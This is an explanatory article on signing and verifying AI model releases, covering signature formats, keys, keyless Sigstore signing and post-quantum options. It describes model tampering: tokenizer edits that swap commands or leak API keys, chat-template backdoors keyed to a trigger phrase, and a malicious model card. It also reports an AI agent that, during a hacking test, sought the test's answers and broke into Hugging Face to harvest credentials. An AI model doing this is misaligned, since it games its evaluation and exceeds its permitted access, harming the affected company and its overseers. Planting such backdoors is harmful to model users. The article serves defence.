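# Signing and verifying model cards, containers and model components in AI supply chains

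## What a signed model release contains and what a signature proves

Developers usually distribute an AI model as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced, and smaller ones hold settings, a vocabulary and documentation. Many developers publish these files on a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face, and companies copy them to their own machines. Model signing means attaching a digital signature to the files so that a recipient can check who approved them and whether anyone has changed them since. The practice comes from ordinary software, where publishers have signed programs and updates for decades.

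In a hypothetical release, a publisher offers a model with 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the weights take up 16 GB, which the publisher splits into four 4 GB files. The release also includes five small files: a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template, a model card and a licence. A company runs the model from a container, a packaged file system that holds these nine files and the software that loads the model and answers requests.

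### What an attacker gains from each file

Anyone who replaces a model's weight files can change how the model behaves. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who uploaded models built to give misinformation on chosen topics. Weights saved in pickle, a Python file format, can also contain code that runs when someone loads them.

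The configuration file is tiny by comparison, but loading software acts on its settings. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how an attacker can edit the `_name_or_path` setting to make the loader fetch files from a malicious repository. Altering other settings can let an attacker run code on the machine.

A model works on integers, and the tokenizer holds the table that converts text to integers and back. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in the table that ships with Microsoft's Phi-4. One test changed the entry for `ls`, a command that lists files, to `rm .env`, which deletes a file where programs often keep passwords. The model predicted the same integer, but the shell received `rm .env`. Another test added an extra call to the entry for the bracket that closes every list of tool calls. That call sent the machine's environment variables,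 including API keys, to the attacker. Fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so models derived from the release inherit such changes.

The chat template is a short program that runs on every request and arranges the conversation in the format the model learned in training. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's latest message, the new lines put hidden instructions ahead of the operator's. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average with the phrase present, and did not measurably change without it. The attacker needed only the ability to publish a modified copy, without access to training or control of the server.

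A changed model card works by misleading the people who read it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. Its card copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. A function in the script named `_verify_checksum_integrity` switched off a security check and fetched the attacker's commands. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks that number was almost certainly inflated.

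Altering the licence doesn't change the model's output, but it could lead a company to believe wrongly that it may sell a product. The container matters more than any single file because whoever controls the loading software can replace any of the nine files in memory or copy every prompt.

### From training to server

The release passes through five places, and different people can alter it at each one. The last column of the table assumes that the publisher signs the files right after training and that the company checks the signature on its server.

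| Step | Who could alter the files | Does the check expose the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff, or anyone who can change the data, code or frameworks | No: the publisher signs the altered files |
| Upload | Anyone holding the publisher's account token | Yes |
| Hub | An insider, or an intruder in the hub's systems | Yes |
| Company registry | Administrators, automated conversion jobs, anyone with stolen credentials | Yes |
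| Server | Anyone who can write to the disk or rebuild the container | Only if the change comes before the check |

Most of these threats have precedents. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 report that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run, and a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens. Because a model can be altered between steps, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that publishers sign as early as they can, since an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication. It also recommends that consumers verify the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

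In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an autonomous AI agent that used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. Models taking an internal test of hacking ability had gone looking for the test's answers.

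Hugging Face's first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and its check of container images and published packages found no problems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agent accessed. The agent could have done more, since it obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit, container image or package that shipped (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

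The episode is therefore evidence of exposure, not of tampering. A company that had downloaded the example release that week could only wait for Hugging Face to finish its forensic work and trust the result. If the publisher had signed the release with a key kept off the hub, the company could have checked its own copy the same day. Few publishers had signed their models in earlier years; Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the hub's models used its built-in signing option.

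### Digests, signatures, certificates and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, usually computed with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing one bit in a 4 GB weight file changes the digest, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. But a digest doesn't show who produced it, since anyone can compute one for any file, including a malicious one.

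A signature identifies the author. The publisher keeps a private key and distributes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. For the example release, the publisher lists the nine digests in a manifest and signs it once to cover every file.

A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the recipient already trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular name. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues certificates that expire within minutes and tie a throwaway key to a login. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies a file by its digest and makes a claim about it, such as how it was built or how it scored on a test.

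Many download pages show a digest beside the file, which protects against a damaged download but not against someone who controls the page. In February 2016 attackers breached the website of Linux Mint, an operating system, and pointed its download links to a copy with a backdoor. According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, they also changed the checksum (here, another word for the digest) so that the bad copy would pass. A stronger hash function would not have helped because, as Lee points out in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, whoever can edit the link can edit the digest next to it.

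Hundreds of people downloaded the bad copy of Linux Mint in a day. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, records that the attackers never had the developers' keys. They therefore could not have signed their copy as the developers, and a user who already held the developers' public key could have seen the copy fail verification. The user needs to have the key beforehand because an attacker who controls the download page can replace a public key printed there as easily as a digest.

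### Whether a pinned digest is enough

A pinned digest shows that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded them, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point in *Signing is for the bad days*, responding to an objection engineers often raise, that they already have this protection without signatures. He reports hearing the same grounds for it several times in a month: the connection to the registry is encrypted, the registry hashes its packages, and the project's lockfile pins each digest. He concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds very little that anyone can see.

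The example release mostly supports his view. If the company downloads the nine files on Monday and records their digests, these pins will catch any later change in its registry or on its servers as well as a signature would. But if an intruder altered the tokenizer on the hub on Sunday, the company has pinned the altered tokenizer. The same risk returns with every new version, because its digests are new and the old pins can't verify them. The publisher could remove this risk by sending the digests to each customer over a separate, trusted channel. A signature does the same job for any number of customers and versions, because the publisher's identity stays the same while the digests change.

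Pins have one advantage over signatures in that they block malicious new releases even when attackers can sign them. On 11 May 2026 attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The files carried genuine attestations because, as SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains, the attackers took the build job's login token from memory and used it to sign through Sigstore. A customer who installed whatever TanStack's pipeline had signed would have accepted the malware, while one who had pinned the previous week's digests would have kept the previous week's files. A single long-term key stored on a build machine has the same weakness because, as Nesbitt notes, whoever takes over the machine can sign anything. The sensible arrangement is to check the signature when a new version comes in and pin its digest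 from then on.

### Three kinds of claim, and who decides which to believe

CoSAI sorts the claims that people can sign about a model into three kinds, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. In the example, the publisher attests to the nine digests.
- A provenance claim names the process and the inputs that produced the model. The publisher attests that a particular training run on particular datasets produced the four weight files.
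- A general property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Someone other than the publisher can make one, so an outside tester could attest to its own results on the same nine files.

The 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, shows the difference between an integrity claim and a provenance claim. A maintainer put the backdoor into the release archive while assembling it by hand, and the public source code never contained it. An integrity claim over that archive would have been true, since the archive was the one the maintainer meant to release. Nesbitt argues that a provenance rule would have rejected the archive if the rule had required its contents to match the tagged source.

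General property claims are harder to test, because nobody can confirm a bias score or a statement about training data by hashing files. CoSAI handles this with the claimant model, which leaves the judgement to the consumer. The consumer first decides which identities it trusts and for what. It then checks the signature and the digests, and compares the claims with its own policy. That policy may also contain rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. If the consumer learns that an author signed a false claim, it trusts that author less in future.

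This doesn't require a central authority to decide which claims are true, and it leaves evidence of who made each claim. But a false claim can be corrected only after somebody discovers it, possibly by being harmed by it. CoSAI also overstates the protection when it describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated". That holds for a company that requires a signature and learned the publisher's identity from somewhere other than the hub. If the company accepts unsigned models, a dishonest hub can remove the signature and alter the model. The hub can also serve an old version with a known flaw and a valid signature, which Nesbitt describes as a rollback attack.

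### What a valid signature leaves unproved

If the company correctly verifies the signature on the example release, it knows that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these nine files. The model may still be unsafe, and CoSAI is explicit that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher may have signed a model with planted behaviour in good faith. The signature also links the model card to a signer without showing that the card is true. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that readers must take cards at face value, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one.

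The same limit applies to attestations about how a file was produced. After the TanStack attack, the security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said that such a record confirms which pipeline produced a file, not whether the pipeline was working as intended. The cryptography was sound, but SLSA, the project that defines the build security levels, says the build platform did not meet the isolation requirements of the level several reports had credited it with.

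*OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) distinguishes scanning, which looks for malicious code and vulnerabilities in a model, from signing, which reveals tampering in transit. Its example is the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software updates went unnoticed for months, partly because they carried a valid signature. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells scanners and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is fair.

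Comparing digests can also catch changes that scanners miss. The poisoned templates that Fogel and colleagues made passed every automated scan on Hugging Face because the added lines looked like ordinary template code. A digest comparison would have flagged them without analyzing what the lines did, provided the company had the original publisher's signed digest for the template. A scan result applies only to the bytes scanned, but if the company records the file's digest with the result, its server can confirm that it is loading the same file that passed. Neither check helps against a publisher who trains a hidden trigger into the weights and then signs them, since the files match their digests and the weights contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

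## Choosing the keys and identities that sign

Before the publisher of the example release can sign its nine files, it has to choose a private key, decide where to keep it and give customers a way to know whose it is. The usual signing program is `model_signing`, which the Sigstore project developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. It works with a plain key pair, a certificate, a key inside a hardware device or a Sigstore login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0, recommends Sigstore for every training pipeline. That is good advice for a model that anyone can download, but less so for a secret model, because the public service keeps an open record of every signature.

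| Option | Setup | What the public log shows | After a theft | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | Create the pair, send customers the public key | Nothing | Every customer must drop the key | A small team with a few known customers |
| Company certificate authority | Create a root key, issue certificates, have customers install the root certificate | Nothing | The authority revokes one certificate, and customers' software must find out | A company where several teams sign |
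| Hardware module | Buy or rent the device and connect it to the signing program | Nothing | The thief can sign only while access to the device lasts | Valuable models and root keys |
| Public Sigstore | Install the program and log in | The signer's identity, a digest and the approximate time | The thief can sign until the publisher recovers the login | Open releases |
| Private Sigstore instance | Run a certificate authority and a log, have customers install the root | Nothing | As with public Sigstore, but only the company sees the log | Large companies with confidential models |

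### Keys that the publisher keeps

A bare key pair is the quickest to set up. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of the program's documentation, gives two commands that create the pair and a third that signs with it. The customer can verify the signature offline with only the public key. But anyone who steals the private key file can sign from any computer without the publisher noticing.

An expiry date on the key limits the damage if the customer's software enforces it. Until version 1.2.1, Sigstore's Go library, sigstore-go, did not enforce expiry dates on long-lived keys because it never compared the time of a signature with the key's validity period, according to the OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-54787* (2026).

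A company certificate authority makes it easier to replace keys. Customers install its root certificate once and then accept any team key that the authority has certified. If someone steals one team's key, the authority revokes (withdraws) that key's certificate, and the other teams' certificates stay valid. The hard part is informing every program that trusts the revoked certificate.

An incident at the commercial certificate authority eMudhra in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to withdraw trust from certificates. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that eMudhra had generated eight intermediate certificates, which sit between the root and ordinary certificates, in a way that let anyone recover their private keys. Browsers blocked them through revocation lists, but programs with their own copies of the trusted roots had to ship new versions. Mozilla listed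 the eight on 17 October, and the Go team, which heard two days later, released a fix in under seven and a half hours. Nesbitt's next issue reports that on 28 October the copies of git, curl and Python that Apple ships with macOS still trusted the certificates. A company that verifies models only on its own servers can react faster, but one that sells to outside customers depends on those customers to update their software.

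A hardware security module is a device that signs on request without releasing the private key. It can hold either a bare key or the key behind a certificate. An intruder on the signing machine can request signatures but can't extract the key, so they can't forge more signatures once the publisher cuts off access. `model_signing` connects to these devices through PKCS #11, a standard interface, and accepts three types of elliptic-curve key on them.

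Hardware can't make up for a weak signature scheme. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an older scheme. Standards bodies had already deprecated keys that short, but a hardware security module would not have protected anyone still using them.

### Keyless signing step by step

Keyless signing replaces the long-term key with a login. Suppose that a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, signs the example release.

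1. The job asks GitHub for a login token, a short-lived signed statement of which workflow is running. A person would log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The signing software generates a new key pair and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's name for about ten minutes.
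4. The software computes the digests of the nine files and signs the list with the private key.
5. It sends a digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns proof that it recorded them. A timestamp authority, a service that signs statements of the time, can also supply evidence of when the signature existed.
6. The software throws the private key away and saves the certificate, signature and proof in a small file that travels with the model.

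A customer may check the release a year later, after the certificate has expired. The customer tells its software which workflow name and login provider to expect. The software confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate to that name and that the signature matches the certificate's public key. It also checks the log entry or timestamp to confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Finally, it hashes the nine files again and compares the results with the signed list.

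The customer has to supply the expected name because anybody with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate in their own name. `model_signing` therefore has no default identity for verification. The developer-tool installer mise tightened this check in version 2026.10.0, according to Nesbitt's issue of 3 October. It now requires keyless signatures to match a pinned identity and no longer accepts partial matches when it checks GitHub workflows.

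A GitHub workflow's identity includes the organization, repository, workflow file and branch. If the publisher renames the file, customers' checks will fail until the customers update the expected name. A person's identity is an email address, which causes trouble when that person changes jobs. A dedicated signing workflow is usually the better choice for a release that many customers will verify.

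### What the public log reveals

The public log receives a digest, so the weights stay private. But the certificate in each entry shows who signed, and the log is append-only, so the publisher can't delete an email address or a revealing repository name. Sigstore also offers the log as a dataset that anyone can query. A competitor could search for the publisher's workflow and learn that the publisher had signed something weeks before a launch.

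The same openness helps the publisher detect misuse. If a dishonest insider signs a model and passes it off as the company's own, the company can discover this from the log, but only if someone is watching for the company's identity. By then customers may have loaded the model. Sigstore's announcement therefore overstates the protection when it presents log monitoring as a way to stop such an insider.

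Detection also depends on the verification software checking that the log entry matches the file. Cosign, Sigstore's program for signing containers, had a bug in this check until versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed it in early 2026. GitHub's *GHSA-whqx-f9j3-ch6m* (2026) describes how someone with a stolen key or login could attach an unrelated log entry to a signature and have Cosign accept it. A publisher watching the log would then have seen no entry for the malicious file.

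A company that can't accept public entries can run its own copy of Sigstore. Customers first register the instance's root file with one command, and later key changes reach them automatically. They need to get that first file through a channel they trust, just as they need the public key beforehand with any other method.

A private instance also lets the company choose its signature schemes. In *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) set up a private log that accepted only two schemes and showed that it rejected a signature made with another. But the company must then guard and monitor its own certificate authority and log. An intruder who controlled both could issue certificates in any employee's name, and no outsider would see the entries.

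### The Sigstore flaw of December 2026

Keyless signing assumes that nobody can make new signatures under a certificate once it has expired and the key is gone. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that broke this assumption. Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, found the flaw with an AI-driven testing system.

In Ed25519, a common signature scheme, a public key is a point on a curve, and one of those points acts like zero in ordinary arithmetic. The flaw arose because Sigstore accepted that point as a valid public key. With that key, the file's content does not affect the verification calculation, so a single fixed signature passes for every file.

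Timestamps made this much worse. A timestamp shows when a signature existed, but it doesn't cover the file separately. Because the same signature fitted every file, an attacker could reuse a timestamp from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid for files created months later. One stolen login token was therefore enough to sign as the victim indefinitely. Changing the victim's password would not have stopped the attacker, who no longer needed to log in.

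Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers shipped fixes for the Go, Rust and Python code the same day. Users need to update every program that checks Sigstore signatures, including Cosign and anything built on sigstore-go, sigstore-rust or sigstore-python, such as `model_signing`, which uses the Python library. Companies with a private Sigstore instance should also update Fulcio, since the maintainers filed the advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, under that project. It would also be prudent to use the new software to recheck any release that the old software accepted.

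### Malicious releases with valid signatures

An attacker who controls the publisher's signing job doesn't need a flaw in Sigstore, as the TanStack attack of May 2026 showed.

In December 2024, a similar attack had already compromised Ultralytics, a popular software package for image-recognition models. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that the first malicious versions came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers used a leaked access token to upload a later batch without attestations, which let investigators tell the two groups apart. A customer that required attestations would have rejected the later batch but still installed the first.

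Sometimes an attacker can take over a signing identity without breaking into anything. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that whoever claimed certain abandoned GitHub repository names could publish to more than 1,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The registry had linked publishing rights to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. Zorz reports no malicious release, and npm now cancels unvalidated settings after 48 hours. Customers who pin a workflow's name run a similar risk, because they trust whoever controls that name on the day of signing.

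Training pipelines install many outside packages, and malicious code in any of them could alter a model's weights before the publisher signs them. Short-lived certificates don't help, because the code can act while the job is running. The publisher can protect the login token by signing in a small separate job that reads the nine files and runs none of the training software, but this doesn't protect the weights. The publisher could add a second signature from a release manager with a hardware key, and customers could require both. An attacker would then have to take over the pipeline and persuade the manager to approve the result. This works only if the manager checks something independent, such as the digests that the training machines recorded.

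Customers can also wait before installing new releases. Version 2.11 of Composer, the PHP package manager, added a setting that holds back new versions for a chosen period, with an override for urgent security fixes. The delay gives other people time to find malicious code. It protects less against altered model weights, because a hidden trigger can go unnoticed for months.

The choice of key affects the clean-up after a theft. With keyless signing, customers' software keeps accepting a malicious signature after the certificate expires, because the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The publisher has to search the log for signatures it didn't make and send customers the digests to block. With a bare key, there is no log to search, and without trustworthy timestamps nobody can tell the publisher's earlier signatures from the thief's. The publisher must then retire the key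 and sign every good release again.

Preventing token theft takes less effort than either. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the US standards and cybersecurity agencies finished guidance in September 2026 on protecting cloud access tokens.

### Post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key in the signature schemes now in common use. Anyone who did this could sign as the key's owner. In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, therefore approved ML-DSA, a replacement that relies on different mathematics.

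The change did not seem urgent at first. Sigstore (2025) saw little reason for ordinary internet users to worry. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, but they can't forge a signature until they can break the signature scheme.

The outlook changed on 2 December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced that day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum schemes.

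Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so a publisher can't tell from the statement whether its signatures are affected. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

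The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Anthropic had separately published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, a few days earlier. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed those results and remained confident in its standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) still gives replacing encryption priority over replacing signatures, but he no longer thinks post-quantum authentication, which includes signing, can wait.

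For US national security systems, the policy that Sigstore quotes requires new products and services that protect users or updates to use the NSA's approved algorithms, called CNSA 2.0, from 1 January 2027. The requirement extends to all protocol use by 31 December 2031. CNSA 2.0 specifies ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. Outside those systems, a NIST draft from November 2024 would deprecate today's schemes by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. A model publisher that sells to the US military therefore has weeks to prepare its new products, while most others have years under the written rules.

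The new signatures are much larger, as the figures from Red Hat's Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, show.

| Scheme | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, Sigstore's long-standing default | 70–72 bytes | 65 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes |

An extra 4.6 KB is negligible next to 16 GB of weights, but it matters for Sigstore, whose log has to store material for every signature anyone makes.

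Signing tools vary in their support for ML-DSA. AWS customers can already sign files with ML-DSA keys in its key management service. Sigstore's specification includes ML-DSA, and developers can connect their own implementation to sigstore-go. Trail of Bits has written one in Go, but in January 2026 it listed only variants of ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA as supported across Sigstore. The plan for the public Sigstore service was to wait for a vetted version in Go's standard library. The documentation for `model_signing` doesn't mention an ML-DSA option.

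Conner demonstrates three ways to convert Sigstore itself:

- The log adds an ML-DSA signature to its own records. The file that accompanies a signed artifact grows from about 6.5 KB to 16.9 KB, and existing certificates stay the same. An attacker who can break the older scheme could still forge a certificate, though the log would expose it.
- Fulcio puts both an old and a new signature in each certificate. Older software ignores the new one and keeps working, but the file grows to 43.6 KB when the log adds its signatures too.
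- Fulcio certifies requests in batches, with one ML-DSA signature for the whole batch. This needs only about 15.1 KB per file, but signers must wait for a batch to fill and every customer must update their software.

Sigstore's developers seem to favour starting with the log. Hayden-IO, in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, proposes signing the log's checkpoints, its periodic summaries, with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. A thief who recovered a publisher's key would then still have to leave a public entry to use it. *Simplicity through Transparency*, the abstract of a 2026 Transparency.dev Summit talk, also describes a redesign built around the log. Starting with the log would be a reasonable first step for most publishers, since it changes little for customers. However, ML-DSA-65 would not satisfy CNSA 2.0, which requires the larger ML-DSA-87.

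Until the tools support ML-DSA, the publisher could sign the example release's manifest twice, once with `model_signing` and once with an ML-DSA key at AWS. Customers get the added protection only if their software requires both signatures. If it accepts either one, an attacker can delete the ML-DSA signature and forge the `model_signing` one. A forged signature can't change the digests customers have already pinned.

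## Signing all the files of a model together

After choosing a key or login, the publisher of the example release has nine files to sign. `model_signing` computes a digest for each file and signs the list of digests, instead of signing each file separately or packing them all into one archive and signing that.

### Why one signature covers the whole release

Separate signatures don't show which files belong together. Suppose version 1 of the release had a flawed chat template and version 2 corrected it. An attacker could put the old template among the new files, and all nine signatures would pass because the publisher signed each file at some point. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives users' ability to mix and match signed files as the weakness of signing file by file. An attacker could also delete a file together with its signature, and the remaining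 signatures would still pass. A signed list exposes both changes, but an attacker could still serve the whole of version 1.

An archive would also keep the files together, but if the publisher corrected a typo in the licence, every customer would have to download all 16 GB again. With a signed list, the publisher uploads only the new licence and a small new signature file, and customers keep the weights they already have.

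Ordinary hash functions process a file piece by piece, so checking one large signed file doesn't require loading all of it into memory, contrary to another of Red Hat's arguments. `model_signing` reads 1 MB at a time by default, and in an early Sigstore benchmark a machine with 4 GB of memory checked a 14 GB model.

### Inside the signature file

The format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced in June 2025, two months after version 1.0 of the tool. An OMS signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model. It has four layers, from the inside out:

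1. The manifest lists the nine file names with the digest of each.
2. An in-toto statement wraps the manifest. In-toto is an open format for claims about software. The statement has a subject, which identifies the model, and a predicate, which here contains the manifest and the settings used for hashing.
3. A DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) holds the statement and the signature over it, which saves distributing them as two files.
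4. A Sigstore bundle adds what a customer needs to check the signature. For keyless signing, this is the certificate and the log entry.

The tool writes a Sigstore bundle even when the publisher signs with a plain key. Since version 1.1.0 it has warned about older bundles that contain the raw public key and recommended signing again. Either way, customers need the publisher's key beforehand.

Here is a shortened signature file for the example release, with invented digests. It shows the payload decoded, but the real file stores it as encoded text.

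```
{
  "verificationMaterial": { certificate, log entry },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "payload": {
      "subject": [
        { "name": "example-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "7c1f…" } }
      ],
      "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
      "predicate": {
        "serialization": {
          "method": "files",
          "hash_type": "sha256",
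          "allow_symlinks": false,
          "ignore_paths": [ … ]
        },
        "resources": [
          { "name": "README.md", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e02a…" },
          { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "41d7…" },
          { "name": "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "b893…" },
          … six more files
        ]
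      }
    },
    "signatures": [ { "sig": "MEUC…" } ]
  }
}
```

The digest in the subject is the root digest, a single value that the tool computes from the whole manifest. The project's README still describes the subject as a list of files, but García Veytia (2025), in a proposal for a command that prints the root digest, says the tool uses this value when signing. Other people can use the root digest to make their own claims about the same model. For example, a test team can put its results in a statement with the same subject and a different predicate. The publisher may eventually put model card data in the predicate too, a plan discussed in the next section.

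### Signing and verifying the example release

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October 2025, was still the newest version in May 2026. Two commands install it and sign the folder that holds the nine files:

```
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
model_signing sign example-8b --signature model.sig
```

The tool hashes the files, builds the statement, signs it and writes `model.sig`. By default it signs through Sigstore and opens a browser for a person to log in. Nobody is there to log in during an automated job, so the publisher has to switch on `use_ambient_credentials`, which makes the tool use the job's own login token.

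The customer downloads the folder and the signature file and runs:

```
model_signing verify example-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The customer sets `IDENTITY` to the expected email address or workflow name and `PROVIDER` to the login service behind it. The tool checks the signature on the statement and reads the manifest only if that check passes. It then hashes the customer's files with the settings recorded in the manifest and compares the results with the hashes listed there. An attacker therefore can't get a false manifest accepted by editing `model.sig`, since the edit would invalidate the signature.

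The options in these commands use underscores, as in `--identity_provider`. securesign's copy of the program uses hyphens, and so does the Go version that sampras343's *Model Transparency Go* describes. A script written for one version may therefore stop with an error in another.

A fake version of the tool could approve anything. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends having `pip` check the package against a known digest during installation. The tool accepts any version of Sigstore's Python library from 4.0 on, so the customer has to upgrade that library separately to remove the flaw that Chainguard found.

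Now suppose an intruder changes one character of the chat template, turning `!=` (not equal) into `==` (equal). This reverses a condition in the template but leaves the file the same length. The customer's check ends with:

```
Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch
```

Red Hat got this message in April 2025 after deleting the configuration file from one of IBM's Granite models. The wording is misleading because the signature is still valid but the files no longer match the signed list. Version 1.1.0 added details of the cause to the error message, which should lead the customer to the template in this case.

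Harmless differences produce the same failure. Git can change the line endings of text files on Windows, which alters their digests. If the customer hasn't installed Git's extension for large files, it can also leave small placeholder files where the weights should be. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells Granite users to fetch the full weight files first and make sure nobody has added, removed or modified anything. A failed check is a reason to download the release again and compare the two copies, not proof of an attack.

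### The cost of hashing 16 GB

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a model, because the tool has to read every byte. The signing step itself handles only a short statement, whatever the size of the model.

Sigstore's published timings come from a single undated run of a pre-1.0 version, so they are only a rough guide. The test model was Falcon-7B, at 14 GB. The table shows verification times; signing took about as long. The estimates for the example release are the measured times scaled by size.

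| Machine | Method | 14 GB, measured | 16 GB, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB memory | Without splitting files | 11.8 s | 13.5 s |
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB memory | 1 GB pieces in parallel | 1.8 s | 2.1 s |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB memory | Without splitting files | 2 min 2 s | 2 min 19 s |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB memory | 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 21 s |

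Splitting the files made the large machine more than six times as fast. The small machine processed about 115 MB per second with or without splitting, which suggests that its disk was the limit.

The current release hashes whole files by default but can hash several at once. The example's weights come in four equal files, so the large machine might hash them all in the time it takes to hash one, estimated at about 3.4 seconds at the benchmark's speed. Splitting the files would save less time here than it did for Falcon, and it would lengthen the manifest from nine entries to 21, because each 4 GB file would become four entries.

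Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* lists three hash functions: SHA-256, which is the default, BLAKE2, and BLAKE3, which version 1.1.0 added. BLAKE3 spreads the work on a single file across processors, so the tool doesn't split files when using it. Sigstore suggests limiting BLAKE3 to one worker on a spinning hard disk. SHA-256 is the sensible choice for a model of this size, particularly if the publisher has government customers, since NIST has approved neither BLAKE function.

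A customer spends this time more than once. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) advises checking the signature each time someone uses the model, including when a developer picks it for an application or builds another model from it. A two-minute check is a nuisance on a small server that restarts often, but a check of a few seconds adds little to the time it takes to load 16 GB of weights.

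### Settings that leave files unchecked

A check can succeed without covering every file in the folder, because the publisher can tell the tool to ignore certain paths when signing. An example for Sigstore's *model_signing* ignores `README.md`, which is the model card on Hugging Face. A publisher who copied the example would sign eight of the nine files, and anyone could then add a malicious instruction to the card, as the people behind the fake Privacy Filter repository did.

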